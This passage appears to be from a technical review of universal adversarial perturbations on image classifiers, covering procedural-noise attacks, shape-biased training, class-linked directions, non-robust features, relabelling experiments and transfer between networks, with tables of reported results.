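Each kind has only four adjustable settings. The researchers drew 1,000 patterns of each kind at random, without using any network, and added them to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They allowed changes of up to 16 brightness levels, more than the usual 10. The table gives the share of photographs that Inception v3 misclassified, which was 22.3% without any perturbation.

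| Pattern | Weakest | Median | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixel noise | 26.0% | 27.0% | 27.9% |
| Gabor noise | 24.7% | 49.1% | 61.8% |
| Perlin noise | 26.4% | 57.7% | 73.2% |

A typical Perlin pattern more than doubled the error rate, while pixel noise of the same strength barely changed it. The patterns also worked across networks. One pattern caused errors on 86.7% of the photographs with VGG-19, 77.4% with ResNet-50 and 73.2% with Inception v3.

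However, most of these patterns had no strongly dominant label. For about 90% of the Gabor patterns, the most common wrong label covered at most 9% of the photographs, and for about 80% of the Perlin patterns it covered at most 10%. One exception was a Gabor pattern that caused 37.8% of the photographs it fooled to be labelled "window screen". Another Gabor pattern fooled nearly as many photographs, but only 6.0% of them received its most common label, "quilt". Perlin patterns often produced the labels "maze", "shower curtain" and "brain coral", the last of which was also the dominant label of several optimised perturbations.

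A texture can therefore disrupt a network's answers without acting as a feature of any one class. Co and colleagues suggest that procedural noise overstimulates the simple detectors in a network's early layers, which many classes share. Their evidence is mostly visual, since the filters learned in these layers often look like Gabor patches. They also doubt that texture bias, a preference for texture over shape, is the whole explanation. It would explain why an elephant's skin outweighs a cat's outline, but not why a barely visible change to the texture has such a large effect.

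Perlin noise tended to cause more errors when its bands were thin, but Gabor noise tended to cause more when its bands were wide. Wide bands worked especially well on a network trained with a form of adversarial training, perhaps because that training used mostly fine-grained perturbations. This qualifies the frequency result but doesn't refute it, because wide bands with sharp edges also contain high frequencies.

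### Does training on shapes protect a network?

If universal perturbations work because networks rely on texture, networks that rely on shape should resist them. Geirhos and colleagues had trained such networks by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which keeps the object's shape but makes its texture uninformative. A ResNet-50 trained on this collection, Stylized-ImageNet, classified images by shape rather than texture in 81% of cases, up from 22%.

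In *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models*, Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2019) attacked four versions of ResNet50 with the usual budget of 10. As in the procedural-noise study, they counted every misclassified photograph, including those the network already got wrong. The first column of figures therefore gives the error rates without a perturbation, calculated from the accuracies Geirhos and colleagues published.

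| Training images | No perturbation | Perturbation made for the same network | Perturbation made for the ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 23.9% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 23.3% | 88.2% | 81.9% |
| Both | 25.4% | 91.7% | 63.3% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 39.8% | 92.4% | 48.3% |

Greater shape bias did not make the networks less vulnerable to perturbations computed against them. The network trained only on stylised pictures misclassified 92.4% of perturbed photographs, almost the same share as the ordinary network. Co and colleagues computed and tested the perturbations on the same 50,000 images, which may inflate these error rates slightly, but there is no obvious reason it would hide a large advantage from shape bias.

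Training on stylised pictures changed which perturbations worked. The perturbation made for the ordinary network raised the stylised network's error rate by only 8.5 percentage points, while the stylised network's perturbation raised the ordinary network's error rate by about 33 points, to 56.5%. The most transferable perturbation came from the network trained equally on both collections. It caused errors on at least 70% of photographs for every network tested, including a VGG19 and a DenseNet121. Co and colleagues conclude that the new training data changes which features an attacker can exploit but does not eliminate such features.

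Targeted perturbations support this. Co and colleagues computed one for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes on three of the networks. Most had targeted fooling ratios between 50% and 70%, with slightly lower values for the network trained on both collections. Patterns for the same target looked different across networks. For "police van", the ratio was 54.6% on the ordinary network and 68.1% on the stylised one, so the more shape-biased network was easier to fool for this target.

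Combining the networks helps a little because their weaknesses partly differ. When Co and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three of them, accuracy under the most damaging perturbation rose from about 8% to 20.4%, with almost no loss on clean photographs. But they tested the combination only against perturbations made for other networks, and an attacker could optimise a perturbation against all three at once.

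Shape training may help more against image-dependent perturbations. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) reports that a ResNet50 trained on both collections withstood a short gradient attack better than one trained on ImageNet alone. But the link may run mainly from robustness to shape bias, since *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) found that adversarial training makes networks more shape-biased. Gavrikov (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization*, notes the same correlation but doubts that increasing shape bias would make networks robust.

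## Are the directions that fool a network the ones it classifies with?

Jetley and colleagues argue that a network is easiest to fool along the same directions that it uses to classify ordinary images. They say a universal perturbation works because it contains evidence that the network uses for every photograph, and that making the network insensitive to this evidence must also make it less accurate. Their experiments and later work support the claim about shared directions for ordinarily trained networks, but the claim about lost accuracy holds much less generally.

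### Directions linked to a class

A CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. A direction in that space is a pattern the size of an image. Moving an image x a distance s along a pattern d, scaled to length 1, gives x + s·d. A negative s adds the same pattern with light and dark swapped. The component of x along d, written x·d, measures how much of the pattern the image already contains.

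To find directions linked to a class such as "frog", Jetley and colleagues adapted a method from *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017). They moved each non-frog picture to the decision boundary, where the frog score equals the score for the picture's original class, and measured how the boundary curves in each direction. If it curves towards the picture, a step in that direction crosses it sooner. If it curves this way for most pictures, the direction should push most of them into "frog". Directions with the opposite curvature should push frogs out of the class, and flat directions should have little effect. In the 2017 paper, random mixtures of the most curved directions, computed from only 100 pictures, fooled a small CIFAR-10 network on nearly 85% of new pictures.

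### The frog direction

Jetley and colleagues plotted the frog logit of Network-in-Network, a convolutional network, against s for many random test pictures. Along the direction that looks like faint diamond stripes, the logit rose as the stripes became stronger, almost regardless of what the picture showed. The network classified a deer with mild stripes as a frog. The curves for different pictures had nearly the same shape but started at different heights. Along another direction, a strong enough pattern made the network label real frogs as something else.

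The procedure searches for directions that lead to "frog", so the link to that class is expected, but it is more surprising that one straight line leads there from almost any picture. The same happened with other classes, in four combinations of network and dataset. As the pattern grew, the median score of a randomly chosen target class overtook the highest score among the other classes. Moving along flat directions barely changed any of the scores.

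### Why one direction works on most images

The similar curves suggest that the frog logit F is approximately additively separable, meaning that it splits into two parts:

F(x) ≈ G(x·d) + H(the rest of x)

G depends only on how much of the pattern the picture contains, and H depends only on what is left when the pattern is removed. Adding s·d changes the first part and leaves the second alone, so

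F(x + s·d) − F(x) ≈ G(x·d + s) − G(x·d)

H sets the height of each picture's curve, but it cancels out when we calculate how much the pattern raises the logit. The objects and background in the picture therefore hardly matter, which makes the direction universal.

In these networks, G is closer to a U shape, with the logit rising on both sides of a lowest point, whereas in a linear classifier it would be a straight line. Suppose G(u) = 0.01u², and two pictures have components u = 5 and u = −5 along d. A step of 40 along d raises both logits, the first by 20 and the second by 12.

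Jetley and colleagues think this explains dominant labels. Certain directions lead to certain classes so reliably that even an untargeted search for a universal perturbation will end up using them. But every class they examined has such directions, so separability does not explain why one particular label dominates.

### Keeping some directions and removing the rest

A direction could fool a network without playing any part in how it classifies ordinary images. To test for this, Jetley and colleagues chose a few directions per class, kept only the components of each image along those directions, and measured the network's accuracy on the result. In many cases, relatively few highly curved directions preserved much of the accuracy, while the flattest directions contributed little. Accuracy was almost the same whether the chosen directions led towards a class or away from it.

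Accuracy was nearly the same on training and test pictures when only the most curved directions were kept, so the network had learned patterns that also hold in new pictures. Training accuracy exceeded test accuracy, a sign of overfitting, only when less curved directions were added, and the network is less vulnerable along those. This is good evidence against explaining adversarial examples as ordinary overfitting.

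The original universal perturbations and two kinds of image-dependent perturbation also concentrated in the directions that mattered for accuracy. When the researchers confined an image-dependent attack to a chosen set of directions, it needed only small changes if the set preserved the object's recognisable appearance, and large changes if it did not. So many directions together can contain a recognisable object, even though a single one may look like meaningless stripes. Jetley and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in how the network responds to these directions, since the directions carry real information.

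These directions can be found without using curvature. A singular value decomposition of image-dependent perturbations, the method from the original study of universal perturbations, gave similar results and also worked for ImageNet networks. Zhang and colleagues also do not rely on curvature when they conclude, from logit correlations, that universal perturbations behave like features of a class. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of adversarial robustness, notes that universal perturbations lie mostly in curved directions shared by many images, but that curved boundaries are not easier to attack in every classifier.

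The networks in these experiments are all convolutional and date from 2018 or earlier. Ye and colleagues found that vision transformers also have dominant labels, so transformers may have similar class directions. But dominant labels alone do not show that a transformer uses those directions to classify ordinary photographs.

### Shrinking the pictures

If the fooling directions carry useful information, a defence that discards them should reduce accuracy, and the network should remain vulnerable along the remaining directions. Jetley and colleagues tested this on AlexNet with 2,000 ImageNet pictures by shrinking each one from 227 pixels per side and enlarging it again, which removes fine detail. They did the same to pictures carrying image-dependent perturbations computed for the original network, and then tried stronger versions.

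| Pixels per side after shrinking | Accuracy on clean pictures | Fooling ratio, original strength | Doubled | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no change) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.80% | 32.75% | 77.25% | 94.35% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 53.50% | 35.55% | 58.35% | 89.25% | 95.65% |
| 120 | 51.75% | 36.15% | 49.80% | 82.95% | 92.90% |
| 100 | 48.10% | 41.65% | 49.25% | 74.80% | 88.30% |

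Shrinking images to 200 pixels cuts the fooling ratio by two thirds and accuracy by only two percentage points, but doubling the perturbation restores most of the attack's effect. The attack, DeepFool, stops as soon as an image crosses the boundary, so even a slight disturbance can push the image back.

Even at ten times their original strength, the perturbations have only about 2% of the norm of a typical image. Their size alone can't explain the result, since random patterns about three times larger fooled CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, on only about 10% of images.

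Shrinking the pictures gave some protection against these perturbations. A doubled perturbation fooled the network on 77% of pictures at 200 pixels but only 49% at 100 pixels, where accuracy had fallen by almost ten points. However, an attacker who knows about the shrinking can compute new perturbations from the directions that remain, and Jetley and colleagues report that these were as effective as the originals had been. All the perturbations in this test were image-dependent, so the test supports a general link between accuracy and vulnerability but doesn't directly measure that link for universal perturbations.

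### A pattern that works with either sign

Subtracting the diamond stripes raises the frog score much as adding them does. A linear feature could not behave this way, because reversing the pattern would reverse its effect. If two classes are equally common, one fixed pattern can fool a linear classifier on at most half the images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note in their 2017 analysis that an attacker who can choose the pattern's sign for each image can fool the classifier on all of them.

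Jetley and colleagues suggest that the symmetry comes from natural images. A black bird and a white bird against a blue sky have opposite contrast but the same label, so a useful detector has to respond the same way whichever side of an edge is darker. They add that networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, may lack this symmetry because the digits are always light on a dark background.

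The stripes can still be a feature of the network, since the score rises with the amount of pattern present, whatever its sign. But this symmetry means the linear account of dominant labels is wrong about the effect of the reversed pattern, though it may describe the effect of a small step from a particular image.

The stripes also don't look like anything recognisable, unlike the bird and dog heads that Park and colleagues saw in their universal perturbations. The method may partly explain the difference. Jetley and colleagues' directions for a class are at right angles to each other, which could split a recognisable shape across several of them, whereas Park and colleagues optimised a single pattern for the whole class. CIFAR-10 pictures are also only 32 pixels per side, which leaves little room for a detailed head.

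### Does accuracy require vulnerability?

Jetley and colleagues conclude that suppressing a network's response to these directions must reduce its accuracy. But their experiments removed directions from networks that had already learned to use them, and a network trained from the start without using them might be nearly as accurate.

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) confirmed that decision boundaries lie close to images mainly along directions that help to separate the classes. In artificial data with 100 dimensions, only one of which carried information about the label, the median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the informative direction and 12.4 when movement in that direction was excluded. They also swapped the high and low frequencies in every ImageNet picture and trained a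 new network. The directions with nearby boundaries largely swapped too, so the data had determined where the boundaries were.

They then removed the high frequencies from CIFAR-10 pictures. An ordinary network was only 27% accurate on the filtered pictures, so it depended on these frequencies. But the task hardly required them, since a network trained on filtered pictures from the start reached about 90% on the original ones, roughly three points less than usual. High-frequency perturbations were also much less able to change this network's answers.

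Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer. Their data form k clusters in d dimensions, with centres μ₁ to μ_k that are nearly at right angles to one another. Each cluster belongs to one of two classes, marked by y = +1 or −1. The important direction is

u = y₁μ₁ + y₂μ₂ + … + y_kμ_k

The sign of u·x gives the correct class for almost every data point x. Frei and colleagues prove that if training succeeds and continues long enough, a short step along u for one class, or in the opposite direction for the other, will fool the resulting network on almost every point. The direction u therefore separates the classes and also acts as a universal perturbation, with a sign that depends on the class.

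A simple case shows why the step can be so short. Suppose there are 25 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, with centres of length 100 at exact right angles to each other, and ignore the variation within clusters. A classifier that relies on u alone changes its answer after a step of 20, because the step moves the point slightly with respect to all 25 centres at once. A network with a separate unit for each cluster would be just as accurate, but would change its answer only after a step of about 71, which is halfway to a centre in the other class. Frei and colleagues prove that such robust and accurate networks exist for their data but that ordinary training does not find them, so the vulnerability in this setting comes from how the network learns and is not necessary for accuracy.

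More detailed labels can change what a network learns. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Averaging* that, for similar data, training with two labels makes each hidden unit respond to an average of its class's clusters. Training with a label for every cluster instead produces separate units and a robust network. They also trained networks to tell the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five, and one trained on all ten labels withstood image-dependent attacks better than one trained on two. However, detailed labels don't fully solve the problem, since networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 labels are still easy to fool.

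### Directions that carry no information

A universal direction can also be useless for classification. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) study data that fill only some of the available dimensions, such as pictures in which certain pixels are always zero. Training never changes the first-layer weights attached to those pixels, so the weights keep their random starting values, which an attacker can exploit by altering the pixels. They prove that, with enough unused dimensions, moving along a single direction can change the label of any data point, although the required size and sign of the move vary. Starting with smaller weights, or penalising large weights during training, makes the network less sensitive to such changes.

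*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reported a similar result from an experiment with artificial circles of data points, where nearly all the adversarial perturbations were within 20 degrees of perpendicular to the data.

The class directions that Jetley and colleagues found cannot mostly be ones along which the data don't vary. Keeping only such directions would make every picture look the same to the network, and accuracy would fall to chance, but keeping only their most curved directions preserved much of the accuracy. A real perturbation could still combine informative directions with ones along which the data hardly vary, and there are many of these. Melamed and colleagues note that in CIFAR-10, 98 of the 3,072 dimensions account for 90% of the variation between pictures.

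### Networks trained on perturbed images

Adversarial training changes which directions a network uses. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks ignored some high-frequency features that ordinary networks rely on, even though the perturbations used in training were concentrated in the low frequencies.

Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, adapted this defence to universal perturbations. They computed one perturbation for each small group of training images instead of one per image. They measured robustness by searching for the smallest ℓ∞ limit at which a universal perturbation made the network misclassify 75% of images.

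| Dataset and training | Accuracy on clean pictures | ℓ∞ limit needed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 93.25% | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10, shared, no loss of accuracy | about 93% | 22.7 |
| CIFAR-10, shared, stronger | 90% | 44.1 |
| ImageNet (200 classes), ordinary | 77.57% | 8.4 |
| ImageNet (200 classes), shared, no loss of accuracy | about 78% | 15.0 |
| ImageNet (200 classes), shared, stronger | 72.74% | 25.6 |

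A considerable part of the improvement in robustness came without reducing accuracy, which contradicts a strict trade-off between the two. Further gains lowered accuracy by about three percentage points on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. The perturbations that still worked at the higher limits were clearly visible. Untargeted perturbations also produced wrong labels spread over more classes, which suggests that this training weakens dominant labels, although Mummadi and colleagues did not report a dominance ratio.

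Mummadi and colleagues also trained networks to label every pixel in street scenes, and found that the network more resistant to universal perturbations was less resistant to image-dependent ones. An attack counted as successful if the network labelled at least 95% of pixels as they would be in a different, chosen scene. The smallest successful universal perturbation they found had an ℓ∞ norm of 62.5 after standard adversarial training and 111.7 after shared adversarial training. For image-dependent perturbations, the corresponding norms were 11 and 5.9. They suggest that an image-dependent perturbation can erase edges already in the picture as well as add new ones. A universal perturbation has to add strong patterns from the target scene, because it can't erase the edges of pictures the attacker has never seen.

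## Do universal perturbations carry the fragile patterns that help networks generalise?

In Jetley and colleagues' experiments, networks stayed fairly accurate on pictures reduced to the directions along which they were easiest to fool. Those directions must contain information about the classes, but preserving the accuracy took many of them, whereas a universal perturbation is a single pattern. To measure how much information a perturbation contains, researchers train a new network on images in which the perturbation is the only useful clue to the label. Ilyas and colleagues introduced this test for image-dependent perturbations in 2019. Park and colleagues applied it to universal ones in 2021 and found that networks learned far less from these than from image-dependent ones.

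### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks are easy to fool because they are sensitive to patterns that genuinely predict the label. Networks are trained only for accuracy, so they use any pattern that improves it, even one people can't see. If the pattern is faint, an equally faint perturbation can reverse it.

The definitions cover two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f assigns each image a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. E stands for the average over images and their labels, and Δ for the set of allowed perturbations.

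- A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ.
- A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if E[ min y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, where the minimum is over all δ in Δ.
- A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

Suppose two independent measurements separate birds (+1) from dogs (−1), and a perturbation can change either by up to 0.2.

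| | Measurement A | Measurement B |
|---|---|---|
| Average for birds | 10 | 0.1 |
| Average for dogs | −10 | −0.1 |
| Standard deviation within each class | 10 | 0.05 |
| Usefulness, after scaling | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Usefulness under the worst perturbation | 0.69 | −0.89 |

B is the more useful measurement, but the perturbation reverses its link to the label, so it is non-robust. If the perturbation limit were 0.05 instead of 0.2, B would keep half its usefulness and count as robust. Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on the perturbation limit.

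Ilyas and colleagues analyse data of this kind, in which each class follows a normal distribution. If the measurements are independent, the most accurate classifier weights each one by its average divided by its variance, which is 0.1 for A and 40 for B. An average bird then scores 1 from A and 4 from B, for a total of 5. Lowering B by 0.2 reduces the total to −3, so the classifier labels the bird a dog. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves a related result for neural networks on simplified data, where ordinary training mainly learns the non-robust feature even though a robust one is available.

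To test the idea on real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-10 that mostly contained features used by an adversarially trained network. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and altered it until the robust network's last-layer features matched those of the original. Ordinary training on these altered images produced a network that classified 85.4% of clean test images correctly, and 48.2% under image-dependent attack with an ℓ2 limit of 0.25 (on a brightness scale of 0 to 1). Ordinary training on the original images gave 95.3% and 4.5%. A dataset built in the same way from an ordinary network's features gave 87.7% and 0.8%. The training images therefore affect how easily a network is fooled, even when the training method stays the same.

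### Learning from wrong labels

The relabelling experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough to learn from. It has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled images.
2. For each training image, pick a target class at random and compute a small perturbation that makes the network choose that class.
3. Replace the image's label with the target. A picture of a dog with a "bird" perturbation now has the label "bird", although a person still sees a dog.
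4. Train a new network from scratch on the relabelled images, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

The visible objects don't help predict the new labels, because the targets are random. A new network that does well on ordinary photographs must have learned mainly from the perturbations.

In a harder version, every image of a class gets the same wrong label. For example, all dogs might be labelled "cat". The visible objects predict the training labels perfectly, but a network that relied on them would call every dog in the test set a cat. Ilyas and colleagues ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's animal classes into nine broad ones.

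| Labels in the training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels, no perturbation | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Chance accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%, so the new network learned a good deal from both versions about classes it had only seen mislabelled. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret, because dogs make up 118 of the dataset's 203 original classes and may strongly affect the average.

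Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) later confirmed the effect in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*. They reran the experiment on CIFAR-10 with another kind of network and reached 77.1% accuracy with random targets and 42.8% with fixed ones. Perturbations that changed only a few pixels still gave 54.9% with random targets.

However, when they added the perturbations to random noise instead of photographs, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 10%. They suggest that noise may be too unlike photographs for the network to learn anything that carries over. The result also fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that image-dependent perturbations form features of the new class only in combination with their images. A new network can learn from such perturbations because it receives them together with the photographs.

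### Why wrong labels can teach the right classes

Kumano and colleagues explain the result mathematically for a network with one hidden layer, two classes, and training images that are nearly at right angles to one another. Such a network ends up with a linear decision boundary, and the perturbation that pushes an image towards the class t = +1 or t = −1 is

η = ε·t·u / ‖u‖, with u = λ₁y₁x₁ + λ₂y₂x₂ + … + λ_N y_N x_N

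Here ε is the size limit, x₁ to x_N are the training images, y₁ to y_N are their correct labels, and the λs are positive weights. The pattern u is a blend of all the images in one class minus a blend of all the images in the other.

A new network trained on the relabelled images learns from both the photographs and the blend. The photographs have random labels, so their effects largely cancel out over many images, while the blend's effect adds up because its sign always matches the label. With enough images, the blend determines how the new network classifies most test images, and these classifications match the original network's.

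In this setting, u doesn't depend on the image, so every image gets the same pattern, with either a plus or a minus sign. The image-dependent perturbations are therefore also universal. If real networks worked this way, a new network would learn equally well from either kind of perturbation.

The assumption about right angles is restrictive, and Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, drop it for networks with a very wide hidden layer. With a simple loss function, the perturbation for image x_n is then approximately parallel to

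y₁Φ(x_n, x₁)x₁ + y₂Φ(x_n, x₂)x₂ + … + y_NΦ(x_n, x_N)x_N

For standard hidden units, Φ is the probability that a unit with random starting weights responds to both images. Each image therefore gets its own blend, weighted towards the training images that activate the same units. A single blend may contain information about the whole training set, but a universal perturbation has to use one pattern for all images, so it cannot adjust the blend to each one.

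### The same test with universal perturbations

In an appendix, Ilyas and colleagues say that universal perturbations can be regarded as non-robust features and as further evidence that such features are common, but they did not use these perturbations in their relabelling experiment. The 2020 review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* also cites the existence of universal perturbations as evidence that adversarial examples reflect what a network has learned.

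Park and colleagues tested this on their ten-class version of ImageNet, using targeted perturbations with an ℓ2 limit of 6. That is about 1,530 on the 0-to-255 scale, somewhat below the 2,000 in the original study of universal perturbations. Computing a separate universal perturbation for every image would have taken too much computation, so they used one for each batch of images.

To make the comparison fairer, the researchers removed the images that the universal perturbation had failed to move to the target class, and reduced the image-dependent dataset to match. They also made sure that the remaining images' original labels were evenly spread and independent of the new ones. They then trained new ResNet-18 networks with a range of settings and reported the best result for each dataset.

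| Images and limit | Image-dependent perturbations | Universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-class ImageNet, ℓ2 limit 6 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| Ten-class ImageNet, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 limit 1 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

With ten equally common classes, chance accuracy is 10%. In the first row, universal perturbations raised accuracy 13 points above chance, about a fifth of the 64-point gain from image-dependent perturbations, so the signal is real but weak. Park and colleagues note that a ResNet-18 can exceed 30% accuracy even if its features keep their random starting values.

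### How many images share the perturbation

A perturbation can be fitted to any number of images, from one to the whole dataset. Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with different numbers of images.

| Images fitted per perturbation | Test accuracy of the new network | Points above chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (image-dependent) | 74.5% | 64.5 |
| 2 | 57.1% | 47.1 |
| 4 | 61.3% | 51.3 |
| 8 | 57.4% | 47.4 |
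| 16 | 34.3% | 24.3 |
| 32 | 21.8% | 11.8 |
| 256 | 19.1% | 9.1 |

Accuracy drops by 17 points when just two images share a perturbation, changes little as that number rises to eight, and then drops sharply. The last accuracy figure is below the 23.2% in the main experiment, perhaps because this experiment used a single training setting instead of the best of several.

The first drop may occur because the two images split the perturbation budget between them. To test this, Park and colleagues halved the ℓ2 limit for image-dependent perturbations. The new network reached 76.6%, slightly more than with the full limit, so a smaller budget cannot explain the loss. The researchers suggest that a shared perturbation is a different kind of pattern because it has to interact with different non-robust features in each image.

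Most of the loss occurs even when the images are alike, so their variety is probably not the main cause. A pattern that has to work on boats, mushrooms and dogs may lose signal that a pattern for dogs alone could keep, but fitting each perturbation to more similar images raised accuracy only slightly. Accuracy was 23.2% with images from all classes, 23.9% with images from one broad class, such as dogs, and 27.1% with images from one original ImageNet class, such as a breed of terrier.

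### Recognisable shapes and predictive signal

The patch tests linked a universal perturbation's success to the shapes in it. These shapes become clear only when the search uses about 64 images or more. A new network therefore learns most from perturbations that look like noise to people, and least from those in which people can see a bird. Park and colleagues describe this as a possible trade-off between recognisability and predictive signal.

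However, most of the signal is lost by 32 images, before clear shapes appear, so the shapes do not directly replace it. Between 32 and 256 images, the shapes become much clearer, but accuracy falls by less than three points. Making a perturbation recognisable therefore seems to remove little signal by itself.

Both changes could instead come from fitting one pattern to many images, which cancels whatever suits only one of them. The cancelled part may hold much of the signal, and removing it makes a faint head or wing easier to see.

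The shapes also complicate the original description of non-robust features as incomprehensible to people. Park and colleagues suggest that some of these features may be ordinary visual cues, such as a bird's head, at a contrast too low for people to notice. Such a feature would be fragile because it is faint, but people could recognise it if its contrast were increased.

### Could visible features explain the remaining signal?

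When accuracy is only 13 to 17 points above chance, a small flaw in the experiment could account for the whole margin. The main worry is leakage of robust features. A small perturbation can make a dog slightly more birdlike in ways that even a robust network would detect, though the image still wouldn't look like a bird. Over thousands of images, a new network could learn from that slight shift alone, without using any non-robust features.

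Park and colleagues checked for leakage using the ℓ∞ perturbations, which had given 26.5% accuracy in the main experiment. They first switched from random targets to fixed ones, so that the visible features of each image pointed to the wrong class. Accuracy fell to 19.1%, still well above the 10% expected by chance. A slight shift in the robust features is unlikely to explain this result, because it would have been far weaker than the misleading evidence from the object itself.

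Second, they took networks already trained on clean images, froze their features, and trained only a final linear layer on the relabelled images.

| Source of the frozen features | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 36.9% |
| Ordinary ResNet-18, different starting weights | 35.0% |
| Ordinary VGG16 | 26.4% |
| Adversarially trained network | 22.3% |

The robust network's features capture some of the signal, so there is probably some leakage. But ordinary features capture more, even when they come from a network that wasn't used to make the perturbations. The 22.3% is also below the 26.5% that a network reached when it learned its own features from the relabelled images. That gap is narrow, and the experiment with fixed targets is the stronger evidence that universal perturbations contain non-robust features.

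The test with the amplified "bird" perturbation supports the same conclusion. The adversarially trained network ignored that perturbation but responded to one that Park and colleagues made for that network, so the method could have detected robust features if the ordinary perturbation had relied on them.

### Weak signal or too few patterns?

The low accuracy might also reflect how the researchers built the dataset. Suppose it has 10,000 images, each with its own perturbation. That gives 10,000 different patterns. If 16 images share each perturbation, there are only 625 patterns, and if 256 share each, there are about 39, or about four for each of the ten classes. A network could memorise 39 patterns, label every training image correctly and learn nothing about real birds. The accuracy would be low because the patterns repeat, even if each one contained plenty of information.

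Park and colleagues considered this problem and found that using more universal perturbations improved accuracy only marginally. The results for small groups also suggest that memorisation is not the main cause of the drop in accuracy. Even when only two images share each perturbation, accuracy is already 17 points lower.

But generating more perturbations does not necessarily add variety, since repeated searches for the same target tend to find similar patterns. When Park and colleagues added a penalty to make the network's internal responses to the perturbations differ, the same shapes mostly moved to new positions. Small dot products between perturbations do not always show that they are diverse, since two copies of the same bird's head in different corners have a dot product of zero. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had relied on this measure when they described their universal perturbations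 as diverse.

Training a network on the 60 original classes and targeting individual kinds of bird increased variety the most, producing the chicken outline and the ostrich neck. Park and colleagues say that making the perturbations more visually diverse had only a limited effect on accuracy, but they give no figures.

In the frozen-feature test, a final layer trained on the relabelled images using an ordinary network's features reached 36.9% accuracy, ten points higher than a network that had to learn everything from those images. Some of the signal was therefore present but hard for a new network to learn, possibly because of repetition. However, the frozen features came from a network that had already learned to tell birds from dogs in clean photographs, so the final layer only had to learn which label went with which features. Even with this advantage, it got most test images wrong.

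A cleaner control would add each image-dependent perturbation to 256 different images, relabel them all, and test whether accuracy drops to the same level. Park and colleagues don't report this experiment. On their evidence, repetition may lower the score somewhat, but weak signal better explains most of the gap.

### Do other networks respond to the same perturbation?

A second way to look for features of the data is to test whether a perturbation transfers to other networks. Networks trained on similar photographs should learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that uses these features should transfer. A perturbation that exploits a quirk in one network's weights, which *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls an adversarial bug, is less likely to work on other networks.

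Ilyas and colleagues tested this link for image-dependent perturbations. They used a ResNet-50 to make a relabelled dataset and trained five kinds of network on it. The kinds that learned most from the dataset were also the ones that the ResNet-50's perturbations fooled most often after ordinary training. One would expect this if the same features caused both results.

Park and colleagues compared how well targeted universal and image-dependent perturbations transfer between networks. They computed both kinds on a ResNet-18, then tested them on a VGG16 and on a second ResNet-18 with different starting weights. They counted only perturbed images that had fooled the first network, because universal perturbations fooled it less often, which could have skewed the comparison. For all ten target classes, universal perturbations transferred less well than image-dependent ones to both networks.

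With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, targeted universal perturbations barely transfer between families of networks. Zhang and colleagues used COCO photographs to compute a "sea lion" perturbation on each of five networks, then tested each perturbation on all five. The table gives the targeted fooling ratios.

| Made on | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG16 | VGG19 | ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 49.61% | 0.01% | 0.13% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
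| GoogLeNet | 0.02% | 62.06% | 0.17% | 0.14% | 0.34% |
| VGG16 | 0.03% | 0.02% | 82.90% | 13.69% | 0.01% |
| VGG19 | 0.02% | 0.02% | 44.53% | 75.61% | 0.01% |
| ResNet152 | 0.03% | 0.07% | 1.63% | 1.05% | 70.20% |

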